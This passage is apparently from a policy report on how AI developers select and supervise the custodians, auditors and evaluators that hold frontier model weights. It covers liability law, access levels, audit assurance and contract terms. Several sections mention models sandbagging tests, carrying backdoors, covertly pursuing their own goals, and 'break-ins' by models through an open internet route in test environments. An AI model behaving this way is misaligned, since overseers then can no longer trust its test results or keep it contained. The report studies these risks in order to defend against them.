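The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has the most direct statement about outside companies, but it is also voluntary. Under it, a developer that works with an external provider "shall undertake a due diligence assessment" and should ensure that the provider follows the code. The code would support running the checks in the previous section, but it does not help a developer choose between two candidates that pass them.

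### Negligent selection and duties that stay with the developer

In the United States, a company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, but it can be liable for its own negligence in choosing the contractor. Under section 411 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a company that doesn't take reasonable care to find a competent and careful contractor may be liable for physical harm to third parties. The rule applies to work that is physically dangerous unless done skilfully, and to duties the company itself owes to third parties. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, published the Restatement in 1965 as a summary of the common law. It is not law by itself, but courts often follow it.

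Suppose a developer hires a custodian without asking about past incidents, and the custodian has twice failed to close former employees' accounts. A former employee uses one of these accounts to steal the weights. A criminal group then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family could argue that a basic check would have revealed the weakness. This argument would fail if the thief had instead bribed a guard with a clean record, because the harm has to result from whatever made the custodian a bad choice.

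The family would still have a hard case. It would have to show that the stolen model made a difference, and the criminals might have managed with another one. The developer would blame the criminals, although this defence is weaker when the risk of theft is what made the choice of custodian careless. Section 411 covers physical harm, so a bank that lost only money would probably need a different legal argument. How courts would apply the rule to model weights is untested.

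Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that a company can hire a contractor to do the work but remains liable if the contractor is negligent, however carefully it chose the contractor. American courts have treated some statutory safety duties and some unusually dangerous activities this way. A claimant could argue that holding a frontier model belongs in this group, citing California's finding that such models may pose catastrophic risks. A developer could answer that SB 53 mainly requires it to publish and follow a plan, and that millions of people use these models every day without being hurt. Neither argument is clearly right. Article 55 is simpler because it puts the duty on the provider, with no exception for providers that rent their machines.

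### What trustees have to do

Trust law has a more complete rule on delegation. Section 807 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most US states have enacted in some form, lets trustees delegate work that a prudent trustee could properly delegate. The trustee must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, setting the terms, and periodically reviewing the agent's work.

Trust law is only an analogy here, because a developer is not a trustee and the public has no legal interest in its weights, but the analogy is useful. A trustee who delegates must choose the agent carefully, set the terms of the delegation and monitor the agent's work. A developer that spends six months choosing a custodian, signs a vague contract and never visits again would have done only the first of these.

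Lawmakers should be careful about copying the rest of section 807, under which a trustee who delegates carefully is not liable for the agent's actions. That rule is fairer in a trust because the agent owes a duty to the trust, which can sue to recover its losses. If a custodian loses a frontier model, the victims could be strangers in another country, and the harm could be many times what the custodian is worth. Releasing the developer from liability would leave many victims with nobody to sue.

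### Why common practice may not be enough

A developer accused of negligence will probably say that it did what every other developer does. The best-known American case on this defence concerned two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, that lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings, but few tugs did at the time. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

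The same reasoning could apply to confidential computing. If it costs little, works on the machines a custodian already has, and would have stopped a theft, a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that its rivals also left their weights readable in memory.

But the shipowner in *The T.J. Hooper* could have bought a suitable radio cheaply, whereas nobody can buy SL5 protection today. The case also does not require the best radio on the market. Ordinary negligence law requires a precaution only if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm, a formula Hand set out later. A developer that takes every precaution this test requires has met its duty, even if a safer custodian was available.

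### A duty to choose the safest custodian available

A safest-available duty would require more than this. After rejecting every candidate that fails the minimum standard, the developer would have to choose the remaining candidate with the lowest risk of serious harm. Under a strict version, it would have to do so whatever the price. Under a qualified version, it could choose a less safe custodian if the safest one's extra cost was far out of proportion to the extra safety.

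None of the AI laws and codes above contains either version, though the EU code comes closest. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories will often need "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The Future Society's *Determining State of the Art AI Risk Management* explains that the code ties this phrase to the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", so expectations can rise without a change to the text. This requirement applies to a developer's methods in general and does not establish a rule for choosing between companies.

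*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the act's ideas of state of the art and acceptable remaining risk to the British safety-law principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". That principle is one of two good models for a duty about custodians.

The other is American. In 1978 Congress required the "best available and safest technologies" on new offshore drilling and production operations, and on existing ones wherever practicable. The requirement is less strict than its name suggests. It covers only technology that the regulator finds economically feasible, and only where equipment failure would significantly affect safety, health or the environment. The regulator can also excuse operators if the incremental benefits are "clearly insufficient" to justify the incremental costs. Under its regulations, an operator that follows the other drilling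 rules is presumed to use such technology already, unless the regulator decides otherwise.

Drilling equipment is also easier to rank than custodians. An engineer can test two valves under the same pressure, and the better valve will probably still be better next year. A custodian's security can change quickly, for example if it hires a careless administrator or gets a new owner. If lawmakers borrow the drilling rule, they should require developers to repeat the comparison from time to time.

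The British rule leaves the first decision to the company. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts interpret this phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. The company must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and can leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In court, the company has to prove that they are.

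British law sets no figure for gross disproportion. In evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 where the risk was low and up to 10 where it was high. With a factor of 3, a company must buy a safety improvement worth $10 million unless it costs more than $30 million.

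### What "available" should mean

A developer could escape the duty by calling every expensive or inconvenient custodian unavailable, so the rule needs to define "available". A custodian should count as available if it is willing to take the work, has the capacity, can be ready in time, and can lawfully do the work where it is located.

A custodian should not count as unavailable because its price is high. The qualified duty already includes a comparison of extra cost with extra safety, so considering price when deciding availability too would give the developer two chances to reject the same company over price.

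Whether a custodian has enough capacity depends on the job. A safer custodian with 1,000 suitable chips is not available for a service that needs 10,000. The developer should ask whether it could launch a smaller service there before sending a tenth of the work there and the rest to a less secure company, because splitting the work would create a second copy of the weights for thieves to target.

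Time needs more careful treatment because a developer can create its own emergency. The SL3 controls can take up to a year to introduce, so a developer that starts looking a month before a launch will find almost no company ready, and it should not benefit from starting late. The time available for the search should be counted from when the developer could first have reasonably foreseen needing a custodian. If the safest company would be ready three months after the others, the developer can add the cost of the delay to that company's price.

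Location should rule out a custodian only if the law forbids the arrangement or the work cannot be done from there. If a customer's data must stay in the EU, a data centre in Texas cannot process that customer's queries, but it may still be used to train the next model. The danger that a location exposes the weights to a hostile government should instead be counted in the estimate of risk.

The developer should compare custody arrangements as well as custodians, because a mediocre cloud company that holds an encrypted file without the keys may be safer than an excellent one with a readable copy. The developer should also compare every candidate with keeping the weights itself.

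### A worked case

Suppose three custodians, unrelated to the candidates scored earlier, have met the minimum standard and are available. The table shows each one's yearly price and yearly chance of theft, with results for a theft that would do $5 billion or $50 billion of harm. Expected harm is the chance of theft multiplied by the harm, and the total adds the price.

| Custodian | Chance of theft | Price | Expected harm at $5bn | Total at $5bn | Expected harm at $50bn | Total at $50bn |
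|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $20m | $100m | $120m | $1,000m | $1,020m |
| B | 1% | $50m | $50m | $100m | $500m | $550m |
| C | 0.8% | $150m | $40m | $190m | $400m | $550m |

At $5 billion, a developer weighing cost against benefit would choose B, which has the lowest total of cost and expected harm. The gross-disproportion test with a factor of 3 also leads to B. Moving from A to B costs $30 million more and prevents $50 million of expected harm, so the developer must do it. Moving from B to C costs another $100 million and prevents only $10 million of expected harm. That cost is ten times the benefit, so the developer can refuse under this test, although a strict duty would still require C.

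At $50 billion, B and C have the same total, so weighing cost against benefit gives no reason to prefer either. C is the choice under both of the other tests. The extra cost of $100 million now equals the expected harm it prevents, which is far below three times that harm.

The developer has to compare each custodian with the next safest one, because most of the safety gained by moving from A to C is also available from B for $30 million. A direct comparison of C with A at $5 billion would miss this. C would cost $130 million more than A and prevent $60 million of harm, and because the cost is only 2.2 times the benefit, C would seem to be required. The American drilling statute avoids this mistake by referring to incremental costs and benefits.

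The totals so far include harm to everyone, but a developer counting only its own losses would choose differently. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, its total is $30 million with A, $55 million with B and $154 million with C, so it would choose A. B becomes cheaper for the developer only when its own loss exceeds $3 billion. The people who would suffer the rest of the harm have no say in the choice, which is the best argument for a legal duty. The American penalties are too small to change the developer's choice. A $1 million fine is a thirtieth of what the developer saves each year by choosing A over B, and neither state fines a developer just for making that choice.

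### How uncertain the probabilities are

In practice, nobody can tell a 1 per cent annual risk from a 0.8 per cent one. If the figures were exactly right, B would have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a theft and C a 92 per cent chance, so a clean record over a decade is almost no evidence of which is safer. Distinguishing them reliably from thefts alone would take roughly 35,000 years of records for each type of custodian. RAND's estimates of attackers' success come in bands far too broad to show the difference.

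At $5 billion, uncertainty about C's risk does not affect which option has the lower total. B's would be lower even if C had no risk, because C's price alone is $150 million. Under the gross-disproportion test, C would be required only if its true risk were about a third of 1 per cent or less. At $50 billion, the decision depends much more on C's real risk. If that risk were 1 per cent, C would be no safer than B and cost $100 million more. If it were 0.5 per cent, C would be better by $150 million.

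The size of the harm is just as hard to estimate, but the developer may not need an exact figure. It only has to judge whether a theft would probably do more harm than the threshold above which C becomes mandatory. With a factor of 3, that threshold is about $16.7 billion, because 0.2 per cent of that amount, multiplied by 3, is $100 million. With a factor of 10, which the British regulator suggested for high risks to the public, the threshold falls to $5 billion.

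These problems are strong objections to the strict version. It would make a developer pay an extra $100 million a year for a difference that may not exist, and candidates would compete to invent the lowest risk estimate. Under the qualified version, a developer should treat two custodians as equally safe unless it can point to a specific reason to think otherwise, such as a hardware limit on outbound data that only one of them has. It should record a range of risks instead of a single figure and explain what evidence would change its assessment.

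### Objections to the duty

If every developer has to choose the safest custodian, they may all choose the same one. Suppose five developers each use a separate custodian with a 1 per cent annual risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 4.9 per cent, but there is almost no chance of losing all five models. If they all move to C, the chance of any theft falls to 0.8 per cent, but a single intrusion could expose all five models. The expected number of models stolen each year still falls, from 0.05 to 0.04.

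That improvement disappears if holding more models attracts better attackers. At a 1.5 per cent risk, C would lose an expected 0.075 models a year, more than the five separate custodians would. The next developer should therefore estimate C's risk with the new model there. If that risk is above 1 per cent, B is the safest choice. A developer can't do this well alone, because it may not know whose weights C already holds and has little reason to care about the danger its own model adds for their owners. A regulator could collect this information and limit how many frontier models one site holds.

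The safest custodian might also raise its prices, knowing that developers have to use it. Under a strict duty, it could charge almost anything. The qualified duty limits how much more it can charge. If the harm would be $5 billion, C's extra safety is worth $10 million, so a developer could refuse to pay more than $30 million above B's price.

Another objection is that small developers couldn't afford to comply. California and New York limit their framework rules to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU code allows simpler compliance for small firms where this is proportionate. The qualified duty would also usually let a small developer with a less capable model choose a cheaper option. If a theft would do $500 million of harm, moving from A to B would cost $30 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm. The cost would be six times the benefit, so the developer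 could stay with A.

A small developer's lack of money should not excuse weaker protection for a very dangerous model, because the victims of a theft would suffer just as much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive does not treat a company's inability to pay as a reason to accept more risk. The developer could answer queries from a smaller, better-protected service, share a secure site with others, or ask for public money to use one. If none of these works, it should not hold the model or hand it to anyone else. Lawmakers should acknowledge that this will keep some companies out of the market.

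The most serious objection is that the safest custodian may still not be safe enough. A developer could pick the best of several bad candidates and use "we chose the safest available" as an excuse. If a theft would do $500 billion of harm, even C's 0.8 per cent risk means an expected $4 billion of harm a year.

The duty can therefore apply only once a minimum standard has been met. British regulators, for example, treat some risks as unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and weigh costs only below that level. Under a similar rule in the EU code, signatories go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a model needs SL4 protection and A, B and C all stop at SL3, the developer should reject all three.

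## Choosing auditors and evaluators who will see or hold the weights

Even a developer that turns away every unsafe custodian needs outside auditors and evaluators to check its claims about its models and security. They usually learn more when they can see more of the model. But an evaluator with a copy of the weights is also a custodian, and a thief can steal the model from the evaluator. The developer has to give evaluators enough access to find serious problems without creating copies it cannot protect.

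Meta approved the outside researchers who received its LLaMA language model in 2023, but a single leaked copy was enough to put the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

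### What each level of access lets an evaluator find

Developers can reveal a lot about a model without giving anyone a copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

At AL1, or "black-box" access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, but has more access than an ordinary customer. It can test versions saved during training and versions without safety training, read the model's written reasoning, and switch off the filters. This lets it find obvious weaknesses and tell whether a model is refusing to answer or doesn't know. But nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so an evaluator that finds no problems may only have missed the prompts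 that would reveal them.

AL2, or "grey-box" access, lets an evaluator retrain the model on the evaluator's own data and see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Retraining gives a better estimate of the most a thief could get out of the model, since a thief could retrain it too. The probabilities make rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1 per cent of the time. An evaluator that asks ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but one with access to the probabilities can see the 1 per cent probability directly.

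At AL3, or "white-box" access, the evaluator can also see and change the model's internal values as it runs. This helps the evaluator look for backdoors and "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted these methods on a closed model.

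Evaluators also need time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. That is long enough to run existing tests, but probably not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

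None of the three levels requires the evaluator to hold the weights, since even white-box testing can run on the developer's servers. However, Hurel and colleagues define the same labels differently, and their AL3 includes full access to the weights. A developer that promises an evaluator "AL3 access" should therefore specify whether the evaluator can read the weights, change them, or take them away.

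Some risk remains even when the developer keeps the weights in-house. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can use a model's output probabilities to work out details of its architecture, and that white-box access might let them recover some of its parameters. The developer should log evaluators' sessions and allow only as many queries as the test needs.

### Which tasks need a copy of the weights

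The table below applies these levels to the work that developers commonly give to outsiders.

| Task | Access that is usually enough | Does the evaluator need its own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the model can help with a cyberattack | Prompts to a version without safety training | No |
| Try to get past the safeguards | Prompts, with the filters on and off | No |
| Estimate the most a thief could get from the model | Retraining on the developer's systems | No |
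| Look for backdoors or sandbagging | Internal values, viewed on the developer's systems | No |
| Confirm that the model on sale is the one tested | A statistical comparison of answers, or attestation | No |
| Check how well the developer protects the weights | Storage systems, logs, staff interviews and a dummy file | No |
| Run classified tests that the developer may not see | A protected enclave, or a copy on a government network | Sometimes |

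Classified tests are the best reason to give an evaluator a copy of the weights. A government may refuse to put questions about nuclear weapons on a company's machines, and double-blind evaluation has not yet been proven on the largest models. A government evaluator that takes a copy should pass the same checks as any other custodian.

Convenience is a much weaker reason to share the weights. An evaluator may ask for them because its software doesn't run on the developer's systems, and the developer may be tempted to agree because it has no engineers to spare. Assigning an engineer to make the software work would be safer. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison for this kind of problem, a practice they borrow from other industries.

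### How much confidence an audit provides

An evaluation usually covers a model, whereas an audit can cover the whole company, including where it keeps its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. The levels have no legal force. The costs below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

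| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; prompts to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Whether one system has glaring faults | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some access to model internals; logs, incident records and interviews | Whether the company followed its own rules in the areas examined | Faults elsewhere; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
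| AAL-3 (high) | Years; full access to every model; continuous monitoring | Whether the company is hiding a major training run or a serious safety gap | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Whether the company is complying, even if it tries hard to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

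These levels are easy to confuse with RAND's security levels, which describe how strong the protection is. An assurance level describes how thoroughly someone has checked that protection. An auditor could do an excellent AAL-3 audit and conclude that the company meets only SL2.

An AAL-1 audit is a weak basis for trusting a developer's account of who holds its weights, because the auditor largely has to take the developer's word. If a developer says that only one cloud company holds copies, an AAL-2 auditor could interview engineers and check the claim against a sample of logs. An AAL-3 auditor could watch for new copies as they appear, and an AAL-4 auditor could also visit the sites at short notice.

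Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect developers' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Developers could not comply with a rule requiring AAL-4 today, because nobody can yet perform that audit.

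Even a thorough audit can miss a riskier model if it covers only the company's best-known product. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and one of their examples is a set of custom weights in a data centre that a customer controls. The auditor should start with a list of every copy of the weights, including those at custodians' sites. Otherwise it could approve the developer's own security while a contractor leaves the same model exposed.

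More assurance also gives more people access, because an AAL-3 audit involves many subcontractors and an AAL-4 audit involves several teams. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing their access in a given year, adding 30 auditors to 20 employees raises the overall chance of misuse from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. The developer can avoid most of this increase by letting auditors inspect the storage systems but not copy their contents.

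### Testing competence

Evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, METR measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Skill in one of these areas is little evidence of skill in another. Brundage and colleagues expect most audits to need several firms, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole result.

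They also propose a system for accrediting auditors, but until a good one exists, developers have to test auditors' competence themselves. A developer could hide a backdoor in a small, harmless model and see whether the candidate finds it. The developer should also include a model with no backdoor, because an evaluator that reports a backdoor in every model would pass a test that contained only backdoored models.

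To test an auditor of weight security, the developer could leave a known flaw in a copy of its storage system that contains only dummy files. If the auditor reads the company's policies and interviews its managers but misses the flaw, the developer has reason to doubt that auditor's approval.

### Testing independence

Even a highly competent auditor may tell the developer what it wants to hear. The developer, or a regulator reviewing its choice, should check who selects the auditor, who pays it, what other business it does with the developer, and what it is allowed to publish.

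Developers usually select their own auditors and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that this has caused recurring problems in other industries, because a company can shop around for a lenient auditor. It would be better for a regulator to choose from a list of qualified firms. If no regulator will do this, the developer's board could choose, which at least takes the decision away from the team whose work the auditor will judge.

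An auditor's payment should never depend on the result, which is also the rule in AEF-1, a voluntary standard for AI evaluators. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still go easy on a client to win next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. Under their proposal, an AAL-3 auditor would have to be paid by someone other than the company it audits. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that an outside body controls.

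Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. These limits are hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15 per cent, and 11 to keep each below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on clients outside frontier AI. A higher threshold is reasonable for now if the auditor publishes the share of its fees that comes from each developer, so that readers can judge its independence.

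Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the companies they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Auditors should also keep consulting separate from auditing, because a firm that designed a developer's access controls would have to assess its own work. Experts are so scarce that banning every recent employee could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let former employees do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it.

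An auditor that works for several developers can also spread secrets without copying a file, because someone who has studied one company's key-management system will remember how it works while inspecting a rival's. A confidentiality agreement helps, but for the most sensitive parts of the system, the developer should ask for staff who are not working for a competitor.

The auditor should be free to publish its conclusions. The developer has good reason to check a draft for factual errors and for details that would help a thief, such as the location of an unguarded backup, but it could also use the review to delay or remove bad news. It should therefore get a short deadline and a fixed list of what it may remove, and the published report should show where it removed something. The report should also list anything the auditor asked to see but was not shown. Brundage and colleagues would go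 further and have auditors assume the worst if a company withholds evidence without a good reason.

Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, do not depend on a developer's fees. But their governments may want to use the model or promote their own AI industries, so these evaluators still have to pass the independence test.

### Testing the evaluator's own security

The security an evaluator needs depends on its access to the model. If it only sends prompts, the main dangers are stolen passwords, leaked transcripts and accounts that stay open after the work ends. Hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically deal with much of this. If the evaluator works with the model's internals, it should do so on the developer's premises or on monitored devices that the developer issues. If it takes a copy of the weights, it has to meet the same security level as any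 other custodian of that model. An evaluator with 20 employees is very unlikely to stop an intelligence agency from stealing the weights, so it should not hold a model that needs SL4 protection, however good its tests are.

Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access to a model contributes to each kind of harm, which is useful for matching protections to access. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. Prompting a model carries a medium risk of theft by imitation. Reading its internals, including the weights, carries a high risk of theft and of accidental exposure. The ability to change the internals is the most dangerous overall, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

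*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sets out practices that the forum's member companies use or are considering. It gives outside assessors three jobs: confirming the developer's own tests, applying different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation may involve only reading documents, so a developer could commission it without giving any access to the model.

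Both reports recommend giving evaluators only the access their task requires, but they differ on who has to make that access safe. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Hurel and colleagues also want a security assessment of evaluators, but they make the developer responsible for every technical control on their list, including protected enclaves, multifactor authentication and accounts that expire. They make most of the procedures and all of the contract terms a joint responsibility, and assign nothing to the evaluator alone.

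Their division makes more sense while the weights stay on the developer's systems, because only the developer can close accounts there or block a transfer. Once an evaluator has its own copy, it has to run most of the controls itself, and the forum's demand for proof beforehand matters more.

The forum's report comes from the companies that outsiders would be checking. These companies benefit from controlling when evaluators arrive and how much they see, and the report says that developers engage assessors at the "times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. It doesn't cover auditing or regulatory compliance. Google supported the RUSI report, but the report says its views are not necessarily Google's, and its emphasis on developers' responsibility suggests that it differs from what Google would have written. Brundage and colleagues have the opposite interest, since Brundage works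 at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models and could gain from more demand for outside checks.

These interests matter most when a developer and an evaluator disagree about how much access is necessary. A developer might say that prompting is enough to look for a backdoor, even though it is an unreliable way to find one. The evaluator should explain which question it cannot answer without deeper access. If the developer still refuses, the evaluator should report that question as unanswered instead of presenting a shallow test as complete.

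### What the law says about outside checks

Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer could use the second exception to avoid outside evaluators by setting very strict security requirements, so the EU's AI Office should ask for evidence of the search.

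The code requires "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues read this as requiring at least AL1, and they report that, under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. On that reading, a signatory can comply without sending anyone the weights. The AI Office could interpret the code differently, and Charnock and colleagues expect their access levels to change as evaluation methods improve.

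California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not make them hire any. On September 9, 2026, the state's governor signed two more acts on outside checks. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, while SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) calls these the first such standards in the United States.

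Both acts are now law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026; GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 813*, 2026). They should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for acts signed this year, unless they specify another date.

A registry could help developers avoid auditors with obvious conflicts of interest. But the standards CIO Dive lists do not cover the auditor's own security, so a developer should not treat registration as evidence that an auditor can protect model weights.

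### Embedded evaluators

Developers have recently promised more outside scrutiny than these laws appear to require. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would work inside it instead of visiting for a few weeks. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

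On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit. All these promises were only weeks old in early October 2026, so it was too soon to know how well the companies would keep them.

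Embedding evaluators at the developer could make custody safer. An embedded evaluator has little reason to ask for a copy of the weights and has time for slow tests that can't be done in a one-week visit. It can also see whether engineers follow the rules when nobody has prepared for an inspection.

But embedded evaluators become insiders. They need the same background checks and monitoring as employees with similar access, and their employer should be able to contact them without going through the developer. They may also grow too friendly with the people they are checking. Rotating them regularly would help, although each replacement adds another person who knows how the developer protects its weights. The developer should not be able to remove an evaluator for reporting unfavorable findings.

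### The incidents in Irregular's test environments

The break-ins by Anthropic's models show that two companies that know a great deal about security can both miss a fault, in this case an open route to the internet. Meta and Google later reported their own incidents. None of the three developers reported losing any weights.

Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. Auditors at AAL-2 rely heavily on samples, so they could easily have missed the problem. Searching every log for connections to outside addresses would have been much more likely to find it.

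All four of Anthropic's faulty tests came from the same partner. A developer that relies on one evaluator can repeat the same mistake across many tests, and so can several developers that share an evaluator. Agreement between their results is weak evidence if they all used the same flawed setup. The Frontier Model Forum notes that confidence grows when independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods, but a shared evaluator using one set of tools provides neither independence nor a variety of methods.

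Sharing an evaluator also has advantages. An evaluator that works for five developers gains experience that none of them could provide alone, and when it fixes a fault, it can fix it for all five. This depends on the evaluator telling its clients, so a developer should ask it to warn every client as soon as it finds a fault that could affect them. For its most dangerous models, the developer should also use a second evaluator with different tools, ideally on the developer's own systems to avoid creating another copy of the weights.

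Responsibility for the open route is harder to assign. Anthropic ran the models, while Irregular helped set up the environment. Each could reasonably have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Hurel and colleagues would make the developer responsible for technical controls, but another organization may have built the system that needs them. Calling the job a "joint responsibility" does not help if nobody knows who has to do it.

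The developer should name one company, either itself or the evaluator, to operate each control and the other to test it. For a test environment, the evaluator could block outside connections and the developer could check the block before the first run and after every change. The check can be as simple as having an engineer try to open a public website from inside the environment. If the page loads, the evaluation does not start.

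## Writing the contract and supervising the custodian

Every contract with a custodian should specify who operates each control and who tests it. But a court can enforce a contract only after a dispute has begun, and it cannot recover a stolen copy. The most valuable terms therefore let the developer see what is happening to the weights and stop it without going to court.

### The terms and the failures they prevent

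None of the AI laws covered earlier prescribes terms for holding weights. The table is a recommended starting point.

| Term | What to agree | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The model, the purpose and the customers; a ban on retraining or imitating the model | The custodian's own AI team uses the model after hours |
| Permitted places | Named buildings and machines | The custodian moves a copy to a weaker site or another country |
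| Keys | The developer runs the key broker, and running machines must renew their approval every 30 minutes | The custodian keeps running the model after the developer objects |
| Subcustodians | Written approval for each one, on the same terms | A backup company with poor security receives a copy |
| Logs | Direct access for the developer, as events happen | An insider edits the records before anyone reads them |
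| Inspection and testing | Visits and staged attacks without warning | Security declines once the contract is signed |
| Incident reports | A phone call within an hour of the first suspicion and a written report within 24 hours | The developer learns of a theft from the press |
| Suspension | The developer may stop the service on suspicion alone | The two companies argue while a thief copies the file |
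| Government orders | Who tells whom, who obeys and what stays guarded | A sudden order leaves the weights unattended |
| Return and deletion | A list of every copy, and a rehearsed procedure for each | A forgotten backup outlives the contract |
| Liability and insurance | Charges for failures the developer can observe; notice if a policy lapses | The custodian saves money by neglecting its duties |

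Cloud companies usually describe locations by region, and one region can contain several data centres. A developer that has inspected one building should name that building in the contract, or the custodian could move the weights to another that nobody has tested.

Logs should go to a system the developer controls at the same time as they go to the custodian's. If the custodian only sends a monthly summary, an insider who can edit the records can edit the summary too. Numbering the entries in order makes a missing one easy to spot.

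The reporting deadline should start when the custodian first suspects a breach. If the contract instead allows 24 hours after the custodian confirms a breach, and the investigation takes three weeks, the custodian could say nothing for 22 days and still comply. Even 72 hours is a long delay for weights, because an intruder who has raised the limit on outbound data to 1 terabyte a day could send out three copies of a 1-terabyte model in that time.

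Custodians will probably resist the suspension term most, because a developer could use it to pressure them in a price dispute. As a compromise, the developer could keep paying during a suspension unless the custodian caused the problem. This would discourage the developer from suspending over minor issues and give the custodian less reason to object. If the custodian holds a readable copy, however, the developer can't enforce a suspension by withholding a key. The custodian would have to agree to shut the machines down itself within an hour and let the developer's inspector seal them.

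Cloud contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. The developer should ask for exceptions to the cap for deliberate misuse and for lying about deletion, although a large cloud company may refuse. It makes more sense to charge for failures the developer can see, such as a late report or a refused inspection, because payment can't undo a theft and the developer may never discover one. At $50,000 an hour, a report a day late would cost the custodian $1.2 million. The charge should stop growing after a day or two, since a custodian that already owes a large sum for a late report may decide never to send it. American and English courts can refuse to enforce a disproportionate agreed sum, so the parties should record how they chose the figure.

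### When a government gives the order

A company may have little time to react to a government order. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in response to a Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

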